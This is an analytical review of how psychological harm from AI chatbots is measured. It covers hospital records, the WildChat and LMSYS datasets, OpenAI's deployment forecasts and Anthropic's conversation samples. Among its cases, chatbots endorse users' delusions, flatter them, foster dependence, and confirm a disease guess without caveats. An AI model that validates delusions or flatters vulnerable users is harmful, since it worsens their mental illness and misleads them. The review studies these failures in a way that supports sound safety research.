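Clinicians are more likely to record alarming chatbot use than ordinary use, so multiplying the 38 Danish cases by 130 would be a mistake. The selection formula gives a better idea of the range of possible harm rates. Possible harm appears in 38 of the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot, a pool share of 30%. If harmful use is 10 times as likely as other use to be recorded, about 4% of the patients who use chatbots have possibly been harmed. If it is 50 times as likely, the figure is 0.9%.

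Patients rarely volunteer that they use chatbots. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that among Belgian students with past or current treatment, 35 (83.3%) had not told their therapist about their chatbot conversations. As many as 77% of US psychologists in an American Psychological Association survey said their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, but therapists who know that some patients use chatbots may not ask each one.

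Often someone other than the patient has to find the evidence of chatbot use. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who came to a London emergency department with delusions, hallucinations, total insomnia and a low fever. Her parents learned about the chatbot when they confiscated her phone, which held thousands of messages going back three months. Some of the replies suggested she had supernatural powers. If her parents hadn't checked the phone, her doctors might have had no reason to suspect a chatbot.

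Even a patient who mentions a chatbot to hospital staff may not be recorded as a case of chatbot harm. A Danish man in his twenties with no history of mental illness told emergency staff that some of his grandiose ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT, but nobody pursued this. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about chatbot delusions and contacted the journalist, and his psychiatrist then read the full chat log. In it, ChatGPT endorsed his belief that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, and the log helped to settle his diagnosis. A keyword search of his hospital notes might have found the word "ChatGPT" but little to suggest harm.

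The search criteria also exclude some relevant cases. The Danish search would miss a note about a patient's "AI girlfriend" if the note used neither of the two search terms. Vanderbilt used broader terms but required a psychosis diagnosis, which would exclude self-harm and eating disorder cases like those the Danish team found.

Hospital records can also overcount harm. Clinicians who note that a chatbot made a patient worse have usually not seen the conversation. Some of the 28 patients might have deteriorated just as much without the chatbot.

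#### People outside psychiatric care

People who never sought treatment are missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and there may be many of them. Only about a fifth of the 185 accounts of harm sent to the Human Line Project mention a hospital admission, although some of the people in the other accounts may have seen a therapist.

Psychiatric patients are more vulnerable than most people, so a complete count of harm could show a lower rate among all users than among patients. The 38 patients amount to 2.7 per 100,000 of the Central Denmark Region's about 1.4 million inhabitants over almost three years. This figure covers only possible harm recorded in the region's psychiatric notes, and leaves out harm that its clinicians missed or that happened outside their care.

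### Why so many cases were first episodes

Among the Vanderbilt patients, 17 of the 28 whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those with neutral use and 29% of those with AI-themed delusions. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. On this account, people turn to chatbots because they are ill, and the chatbots then make the illness worse.

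Part of the result could come from how clinicians take notes. At a first episode they need to explain why someone has suddenly become ill, so they take a long history and question the family. A patient with 15 years of schizophrenia already has an explanation on file, so there is less need to ask. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) urge clinicians to ask about chatbots when psychosis is new. This is sensible advice, but it may widen the difference, because it will make first-episode cases easier to find than others.

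The comparison groups are useful because they come from the same records. Neutral use did not turn up mostly in first episodes, as it would have if clinicians had simply asked first-episode patients more questions about everything. The odds of being in a first episode were 7.2 times as high in the harmed group as in the neutral group, though with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 31.

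A subtler bias could still account for some of that. Long-term patients have years of routine notes, so a passing remark about using a chatbot for recipes is more likely to be recorded. A doctor assessing a new patient may mention a chatbot only if it seems relevant to the illness. Neutral use would then appear mainly in long-term patients' files, and harmful use mainly in new patients' files. This bias could easily double the odds, enough to explain the low end of the confidence interval but not the estimate of 7.2.

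Deterioration is easier to see in someone who was recently well than in someone whose symptoms have fluctuated for years, so raters may judge similar chatbot use to be harmful in the first person and neutral in the second. Bergson also helped both classify the AI use and decide who was in a first episode, so one judgement could have influenced the other.

Age is a less likely explanation. Psychosis usually begins in early adulthood, and young people use chatbots more. This could explain why the harmed patients were more often in a first episode than the patients with AI-themed delusions, whose median age was nine years higher. But the neutral group's median age was 29, close to the harmed group's 27.5.

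Patients having a first psychotic episode may already have had another psychiatric illness. Of the 28 patients, 25 had already taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and catalysed new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. The study therefore provides much more evidence about chatbots worsening an illness than about chatbots causing one.

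### The rise after GPT-4o

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release made up 57% of the study period, so a steady rate would have produced about 16 cases in that time. The monthly rate was roughly 4.5 times as high after the release as before it.

GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users could have contributed, but the dates are weak evidence that it did. ChatGPT is named in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases, and its default model from August 2025 was GPT-5. Chatbot use was also growing. McBain and colleagues found that the share of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from 13.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2025, though the wording of the question changed slightly.

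The Danish records show a similar rise. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, attributes part of it to growing awareness among the staff who write the notes. Østergaard still calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg" and expects the true number to be far higher.

The neutral cases could help distinguish between these explanations. If patients were using chatbots more, or clinicians were writing about them more, notes about neutral uses such as recipes should have increased along with notes about delusions. If only the harmful cases increased, a better explanation would be that chatbots had become more harmful, although news coverage of chatbot delusions could have had the same effect. The comparison would be rough at Vanderbilt, with 17 neutral cases, and slightly better in the Danish notes, with 52 constructive or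 practical uses.

### Asking every patient

The simplest improvement is to ask every patient about chatbot use on arrival and record the answer, even when it is no. Researchers could then count the patients who use chatbots, instead of searching records for mentions of them, and calculate what share of those users were harmed. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, found no validated screening questions on patients' AI use and no standard way to document it. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, published the following month, proposes topics for an interview about AI use, including why the patient uses AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their daily life.

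Diel and colleagues' study in Essen comes closest so far to routinely asking patients about chatbot use at intake. Four patients described using a chatbot to count calories or lose weight, including one with bulimia. The Danish search found five cases related to eating disorders in a population 66 times as large. The Essen clinic specialises in such illnesses, and about a quarter of its patients had an eating disorder, so the comparison exaggerates how many more cases asking finds. It is still hard to believe that only five patients in central Denmark had used a chatbot this way.

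The study also shows how an intake question can miss chatbot users. Of the 1,048 patients, 236 did not answer it. Diel and colleagues predicted from age, sex and diagnosis that 29.5% of these 236 had used a chatbot, almost the same share as among those who answered. But that method cannot detect people who skipped the question because they were embarrassed about their use. The share among all 1,048 patients could be anywhere from 23%, if none of the 236 had used a chatbot, to 46%, if all of them had.

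The wording of the question also matters. Diel and colleagues asked whether patients had consulted a chatbot about mental health. The UCSF patient who was looking for her dead brother could truthfully have said no before her first admission, and so could someone who believed ChatGPT was helping them rewrite physics. A question meant to find delusions should cover any long or intense use.

A single clinic sees too few patients with psychosis to estimate how often chatbots worsen it. Only five of the 812 Essen patients had a psychotic disorder, and two of those five had used a chatbot for mental health. If harm affects 1 in 1,000 psychiatric patients, a study would need about 30,000 patients to expect 30 cases, so several hospitals would have to ask the same question in the same way.

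Researchers could remove the date, the model and whether it was a first episode from the notes before raters judge whether a chatbot made a patient worse. This would stop expectations about GPT-4o or early psychosis from influencing the ratings. Researchers would also need comparison patients: people with psychosis who don't use chatbots, and people who use them just as much but whose psychosis stayed stable. They could reduce Berkson's bias by recruiting some of the comparison group from the patients' neighbourhoods instead of from the clinic.

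Linking the records to chat logs, as UCSF and Stanford plan to do, would show what the chatbot wrote. Hospitals could also compare the cases found through notes with those found through intake questions, and use the overlap to estimate how many cases both methods missed. No study published by early December 2026 appears to combine a routine intake question, blinded ratings, comparison patients and chat logs.

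## Opt-in chat datasets and user ratings compared with full traffic

Measuring a selection ratio requires both a sample that people volunteered for and a sample of the traffic it is supposed to represent. Outside researchers rarely have the traffic sample. In 2026, studies from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic compared volunteered conversations with the companies' own records.

### Who uses a free research chatbot

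Researchers who can't get company logs often use WildChat, a dataset of conversations with ChatGPT by users who agreed to be recorded in exchange for free access. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the first release, which covers about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. A later release extends to the summer of 2025.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) considers who would accept that offer. The chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share machine-learning models, so its users were probably more technical than most. It needed no account and had looser usage limits than ChatGPT, which could have appealed to people with little money, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to make explicit or forbidden requests. Users also had to agree twice to the data collection, the second time in a pop-up that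 mentioned publication. That warning probably put off some people who wanted to discuss a private crisis.

A few enthusiasts account for much of the dataset. Gupta and colleagues found that 34% of the English conversations in the first release asked for fiction, including role-play and erotica. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. This much fiction would distort a count of users in distress, because software can misclassify a suicidal character as a suicidal user.

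Karnam and colleagues report that nearly 95% of WildChat users have only one conversation in the dataset. WildChat identifies users by a scrambled version of their internet address, so some of these users may be the same person on different networks. Either way, the dataset can't show a delusion developing over weeks in these users.

A more serious gap is that *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) uses a version of the larger release that leaves out conversations labeled "toxic", about 1.5 million of 4.7 million. In the first release, a conversation got that label if moderation software flagged any message in it, and such software flags self-harm as well as sex and violence. If the same rule applies to the larger release, conversations about suicide are among the most likely to be missing, and a count of them in the remaining data would be far too low.

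Researchers often filter the data further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) dropped immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, then sampled 100,000 of the rest. That makes sense for studying how assistants fail at ordinary tasks, but the resulting failure rate applies only to the conversations that remained after filtering.

### Who uses a model comparison site

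*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) introduced a dataset of one million conversations with 25 models. The conversations come from a demonstration of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from different chatbots and vote for the better one. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which visitors tend to send adversarial and explicit prompts early on. A visitor who asks for suicide methods may only want to see which model refuses. The dataset therefore probably contains many assistant failures in conversations where the user was not in distress.

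It also can capture little of the harm that builds up slowly, since conversations average only about two exchanges, according to Yan and colleagues. *RAW* (2026) points out that the public files contain no dates or user identifiers, so nobody can use them to calculate a rate per user or follow a trend. Visitors to the demonstration site could also change how random the replies were, so a strange reply may come from a setting that ordinary users of the same model would never have changed.

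### WildChat beside Copilot logs

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot connected to the Bing search engine. They sampled 11,905 Copilot users from April to September 2024. A simple random sample would have contained few heavy users, so they picked about 250 people active on one day, about 250 active on two days, and so on up to 50 or more days. A language model sorted the conversations by task and topic.

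| Topic | Light Copilot users | Heavy Copilot users | Light WildChat users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Light users were active on 10 days or fewer and heavy users on 26 or more. Even light WildChat users did a lot of programming and creative writing, and rarely asked about holidays or home repairs. Hicke and Tomlinson measured the overall difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they differ more. WildChat's topics had a divergence of 0.28 from those of light Copilot users and 0.19 from those of heavy ones. For tasks, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26.

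WildChat users are closer to heavy Copilot users, but still not very close. Creative writing is more than three times as common among light WildChat users as among heavy Copilot users, so WildChat isn't a representative sample of heavy chatbot users in general.

The comparison also depends on what Hicke and Tomlinson removed. They dropped internet addresses that had more than 161 conversations, or were linked to more than three countries, states or languages, because several people probably shared them. The 3,099 addresses they dropped accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the dataset. Some of these addresses may each have belonged to a single person who talked to the chatbot hundreds of times, the kind of user most relevant to dependence.

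Automated traffic was a bigger problem. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the conversations in the dataset began with a long block of text that also appeared in at least 99 others, which suggests that a program sent most of them. They used only conversations from before September 2024, when the worst of this traffic began. The most common opening block, found in about 200,000 conversations, described the chatbot as Zexy, a participant in a group chat on the gaming app Blockman Go.

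Automated conversations can make a harm rate look too low because they add to the denominator without putting anyone at risk. If none of the templated conversations involved harm, leaving them out would raise the rate per conversation by a factor of 1.6 (1/0.61). But the Zexy conversations may be an exception. *A paradox of AI fluency* guesses that someone was using WildChat to run an online agent. If so, the group's members, who may have been real people, would have read its replies, and WildChat would have recorded one user when many were exposed.

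Copilot logs are an imperfect standard for comparison too. Many people used Copilot as a search engine, and looking up a fact was the most common task throughout the six months. Some of the gap between the datasets therefore comes from differences between the products, and a comparison with ChatGPT's own traffic might have given a different result.

The 30 topics don't include personal relationships, and mental health is only part of "health and medicine", so the most important comparison for psychological harm is missing. In Anthropic's random sample, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software. WildChat's surplus of programming conversations would therefore tend to lower a harm rate estimated from it, but nobody can say by how much without knowing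 how often its users discuss their personal lives.

### Predicting failures from WildChat

OpenAI tested directly whether WildChat can stand in for company traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to inventing facts. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the newer model and compared it with the share that the same checks found in ChatGPT traffic after the model's release.

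They measured the error of a forecast as a ratio, with the larger number always on top:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

A perfect forecast scores 1. If the actual rate is 10 bad replies per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both score 2. The researchers added half a case to each count to avoid dividing by zero when a sample contained no cases. The measure suits rare events because subtraction would make a forecast of 1 per 100,000 look close to an actual rate of 10, even though it is wrong by a factor of ten. But the measure doesn't show whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

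Williams and colleagues ran each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on 100,000 WildChat conversations. The mean error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they started from recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An average error of 2.44 is surprisingly small given that WildChat's conversations were at least a year old and came from an unusual group of people, but some forecasts were much worse. In a companion post on the WildChat results, OpenAI reports that 95% of forecasts fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the actual rate, a factor of about 11. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is therefore compatible with an actual rate from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

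Differences between old and new conversations explain only part of the error of 1.75. For GPT-5.4, the largest errors arose mainly because the test set-up didn't fully reproduce the ChatGPT service. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations, though the forecasts had a clearer advantage for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most.

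The result supports using WildChat users' messages to test new models. It does not show whether the replies those users originally received from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were typical, or whether the users were harmed as often as other people.

#### The traffic that served as the truth

The "actual" rates come from a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT does not keep in the user's history), conversations with attached files, business accounts and OpenAI's own employees. They studied only the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, which reason before they answer.

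These filters could bias estimates of psychological harm more than estimates of most other failures. People who are ashamed of what they want to discuss have a good reason to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of having their data used. If they do, the filtered traffic contains too few conversations about suicide or delusions, and a forecast could closely match the rate in that traffic but be wrong about the rate in all traffic.

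#### Why the result may not extend to psychological harm

Two of the 20 categories resemble the harms that users and families have reported. One is replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and the other is replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the assistant. Even the forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were too low for both. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that 3.1 replies per 100,000 would reinforce such beliefs, but the actual rate was 5.2. For dependence, they predicted 10.6, but the actual rate was 32.1.

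Part of the difficulty is that these cases are rare. At a rate of 5.2 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations would contain about five cases on average, but could easily contain two or ten by chance. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear even in a sample of a million.

The method also regenerates only one reply at a time, so it would miss harm that builds up over months of mild encouragement. WildChat is especially unsuited to finding this kind of harm because few of its users appear more than once.

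Finally, all 20 categories describe what the assistant did, so even a perfect forecast would not give a rate of attributable harm.

### Prompts chosen because they caused failures

Williams and colleagues also tested the usual alternative to a representative sample, OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. They checked if a change in a model's score on these prompts predicted the direction in which failure rates changed in ChatGPT traffic. Among the failures whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replies regenerated from ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

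The gap is less certain than these percentages suggest, because they represent 7 and 12 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test could not predict any change. Without extremism, the challenging prompts gave 7 correct predictions out of 10 and the ordinary conversations gave 9.

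The levels differ far more clearly. The table compares the two sources for unsafe replies about self-harm or suicide.

| Model | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Unsafe replies in ChatGPT traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 per 100,000 | 910 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 per 100,000 | 1,310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 per 100,000 | 940 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 per 100,000 | 350 |

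Much of this difference comes from the subject matter, since hardly any ordinary messages are about self-harm. The ratio would be smaller if the second-to-last column covered only conversations about suicide. But the ratio also varies by a factor of almost four across models, so no fixed correction would convert the test score into a rate.

The bias from using challenging prompts can change between models, so it doesn't necessarily cancel out of a trend. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe replies to the challenging prompts fell by 72%, while unsafe replies in ChatGPT traffic fell by 26%. One possible reason is that developers work on the failures they already know about, which are the ones the challenging prompts test for. A reader who relied on the test would overestimate how much safer the newer model was for suicidal users.

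### Conversations that users rated

Claude users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which also sends the conversation to Anthropic. Besides their random sample, Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 of these rated conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so they were the only way to look back over a year.

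The researchers looked for three kinds of risk: that Claude would leave users with false beliefs, that users would let it decide what was right or wrong, and that they would let it make personal decisions for them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three had a higher thumbs-up rate than the 79.8% average. The pattern held across subjects, so it doesn't come only from people giving kinder ratings when they talk about their private lives.

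The ratings show that many users weren't bothered by what the researchers considered risky. They don't prove that users prefer harmful replies, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer.

#### What complaints would miss

A company that looked for harm only among thumbs-down ratings would therefore undercount these risky conversations. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 85% of the risky conversations they rate and 80% of the others they rate. The remaining 15% and 20% get a thumbs-down, so a rated risky conversation is only three-quarters as likely as any other rated conversation to be in the company's sample.

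Users are also more likely to complain about some harms than others. Ratings were still above average when the transcript contained signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. Someone who thinks Claude has exposed a conspiracy against them is grateful for the help. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. Complaints would therefore include many cases of bad relationship advice and few delusions, regardless of how common each actually was.

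#### Rated conversations compared with the random sample

Sharma and colleagues warn against directly comparing rates in rated conversations with those in general traffic, because people choose whether to give a rating. But a selection ratio measures the effect of that choice, and the paper contains enough figures to estimate one roughly.

Before the detailed analysis, a smaller model screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant to the three risks, such as purely technical ones. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, 21.6% passed this screen. In the random sample from December 2025, 110,233 of 1,499,397 passed, or 7.4%. Comparing the odds of passing in the two samples implies that a conversation that passes the screen is about 3.5 times as likely to be rated as one that doesn't.

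A conversation passed the screen if it might be relevant, and most that passed involved no serious risk. The gap is larger for signs that a user had adopted a false belief. These appeared in about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, roughly 20 times the 0.048% found in the random sample four months later. Some of that difference may be a real decline, since the rate among rated conversations had begun to fall by the autumn and newer Claude models had come out in the meantime. Still, anyone who treated the rated conversations as ordinary traffic would probably overestimate this harm several times over.

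Rated conversations can therefore make harm look more or less common than it is. Risky conversations are overrepresented among all rated conversations, but the ones users enjoyed are underrepresented among those rated thumbs-down.

#### Why the share rose during 2025

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply from about June, the month after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The rise continued over several months, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause.

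They suggest that better models might have changed which conversations people rate. If Claude makes fewer coding mistakes, programmers have less to complain about, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining complaints. The monthly figures fit this idea, with the share of thumbs-down ratings falling from 24.3% in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later.

That fall is too small to explain much by itself. If 10,000 rated conversations include 2,430 with a thumbs-down and 300 that are risky, and about 960 of the thumbs-down conversations disappear while nothing else changes, the thumbs-down share drops from 24.3% to 16.3%, but the risky share rises only from 3% to 3.3%.

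A change in who gives ratings could have a larger effect. Sharma and colleagues found that risk also rose within the most personal subjects, such as mental health and relationships, so a shift from coding to personal conversations can't be the whole explanation. But the people who rate conversations about relationships may also have changed. Suppose 30% of these conversations are risky when the user is in crisis and 5% when the user is not. If people in crisis go from 10% to 30% of those giving ratings, the risky share rises from 7.5% to 12.5%, even though Claude treats both groups as before.

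Signs that the user was vulnerable increased more than any other warning sign the researchers tracked, and moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of rated conversations by November 2025. More vulnerable people may have started to give ratings, or the same people may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems.

Anthropic's sample also can't show how many people were affected, because the researchers took about 42,857 rated conversations from each full month, no matter how many ratings users submitted. A rising share of risky conversations could therefore mean that users rated more of them, or that they rated the same number but fewer other conversations.

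Anthropic could use OpenAI's method to separate changes in Claude from changes in the raters. Anthropic would take rated conversations from a single month, have each successive Claude model write the next reply, and count the risky replies. If later models did worse on the same conversations, a different mix of raters could not be the reason.

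## Company estimates from samples of all conversations

The companies that run AI assistants can measure harm in ordinary traffic, which avoids the self-selection in donated logs, shared links and user ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates measured this way. But people can't read millions of private conversations, so software has to find the few relevant ones in every 10,000. Its false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases.

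### OpenAI's weekly rates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week. The head counts below are based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, as are those in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Head count | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
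| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The number of users with at least one sign is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

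The head counts apply only to October 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, but it gave no new rates. Applying the old 0.07% to 900 million would give 630,000 people, which would seem to show 70,000 more in trouble even though nobody had published a new measurement.

Platformer hoped in 2025 that OpenAI would release updated data within six months or a year, but no new user rates appear to have come out by early December 2026. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published in October 2026, gave usage times instead. Teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to a Reuters story summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations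 with a break reminder, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. This is weak evidence that the reminders work, because many of those users might have stopped anyway.

For its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI compared how often old and new ChatGPT models respond badly, using A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of live users. It reported the direction of each change but no rates, and warned of "wide error bars". On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's difficult test conversations but better with live users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result.

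The most recent figure is a forecast from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and predicted that replies breaking its mental health rules would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The fall may be partly due to chance, because about one comparison in ten would appear significant under OpenAI's test even if nothing had changed, and OpenAI did not correct for making several comparisons.

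That forecast is also puzzlingly high. Even 0.02% is twice the share of messages that showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in October 2025, and the share of such messages that ChatGPT mishandled can't be larger than the share that showed those signs. Either the rules cover a wider range of conversations, or the measurement has changed, or both. OpenAI acknowledges that, because its method changed, the new live rates for GPT-5.5 can't be compared with the forecasts it had published for that model.

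### Anthropic's random sample

Sharma and colleagues drew their random sample of 1.5 million conversations from consumer use of Claude.ai between December 12 and 19, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential of each of the 110,233 conversations that passed the screening step to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a scale from none to severe.

The best-known result, 0.076%, is the share of conversations with severe potential to distort users' beliefs about reality. A conversation counts as severe if Claude confirms a delusional belief or gives fabricated information, so the figure is not a rate of delusions. In its summary of the study, Anthropic includes the example of Claude confirming, without caveats, a user's guess that they have a rare disease.

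The choice of cutoff makes a large difference, as these figures, calculated from the ratios in Anthropic's summary, show.

| What Claude might distort | Severe | Moderate or severe | Mild, moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.48% | 2.2% |
| Value judgements | 0.048% | 0.52% | 2.0% |
| Actions | 0.017% | 0.90% | 3.0% |

Depending on the severity cutoff they chose, someone could quote a rate for distorted actions as low as 1 in 6,000 or as high as 1 in 33. Distorted actions are the rarest problem at the severe level but the most common at the other levels.

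The researchers found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. In some of these, users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of the belief. The 95% confidence interval is narrow (0.045% to 0.052%), but it accounts only for sampling error, not classifier mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues report that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind, though the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%.

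The screening step lowers these rates a little. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it kept 88% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If it worked equally well on the random sample and for severe cases alone, the 0.076% would rise to about 0.086%. The screen also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think Claude should empower such users. The rates therefore omit any harm in those conversations but still include them in the denominator.

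### Why the two companies' rates can't be compared

OpenAI's 0.07% describes the user's condition, while Anthropic's nearly identical 0.076% describes what might result from Claude's replies. A user with psychosis who gets careful answers would count towards a figure like OpenAI's but not one like Anthropic's. The reverse is true of a healthy user whom Claude misleads about a disease.

The estimates also use different units. The rate per weekly user equals the rate per conversation times the average number of conversations per user per week, divided by the average number of flagged conversations per affected user. If Claude users average 10 conversations a week, 0.076% of conversations could mean 0.76% of users (one flagged conversation each), 0.076% (10 each) or 0.025% (30 each). Anthropic studied conversations one at a time, so its results can't show which figure is closest.

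Claude and ChatGPT also attract different people. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, which is a much smaller part of consumer ChatGPT use. Even if two assistants behaved identically within every topic, the one with more conversations about relationships would have a higher overall rate of harm.

Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between providers for such reasons. They still illustrate their results with an imaginary chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of which would have severe potential to distort beliefs. They call 100 million a conservative figure because ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users. The calculation is correct, but it applies a rate measured on Claude to a service with different users and a different model.

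Anthropic has published its classification prompts so that others can repeat the study. If OpenAI ran the same prompts on a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, the two companies would at least be counting the same thing.

### How classifier errors distort a rare rate

In an illustrative sample of a million conversations, 200 (0.02%) are true cases. The classifier catches 80% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99.95% of the others (its specificity). It therefore finds 160 true cases and wrongly flags about 500 of the 999,800 other conversations. The flagged rate is 0.066%, more than three times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flags are false.

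OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its October figures that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of relevant conversations. In the announcement, it doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it adjusted the 0.07% for errors.

Epidemiologists adjust for such errors with the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

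With the numbers above, this gives (0.00066 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9995 − 1), which is 0.0002, or 0.02%. The result is correct because the example uses the exact specificity. The next table varies only the specificity, keeping the flagged rate at 0.066% and the sensitivity at 80%.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 99.93% | −0.005% |
| 99.94% | 0.008% |
| 99.95% | 0.020% |
| 99.97% | 0.045% |
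| 99.99% | 0.070% |

A change of 0.06 percentage points in specificity moves the corrected rate from an impossible negative value to more than three times the true rate. Sensitivity has much less effect. With specificity held at 99.95%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the corrected rate only from 0.020% to 0.027%.

Reviewers would have to read a very large number of conversations to measure specificity precisely enough. If they checked 10,000 ordinary conversations and found five false alarms, the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 99.88% to 99.98%, which covers most of the table. To narrow the uncertainty to ±0.005 percentage points, they would have to check about 770,000 conversations.

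Anthropic's published check used 50 conversations. One person rated them on seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable for such subjective judgements, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. For beliefs about reality, the classifier rated about five conversations moderate for every one it rated severe. If one in ten moderate conversations had been misclassified as severe, they would make up more than half of the 0.076%.

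The 50 conversations also came from those that users had rated, and the researchers deliberately oversampled severe cases. Such a sample is a sensible test of whether a classifier recognises severe cases, but it provides little information about how often the classifier raises false alarms in ordinary traffic.

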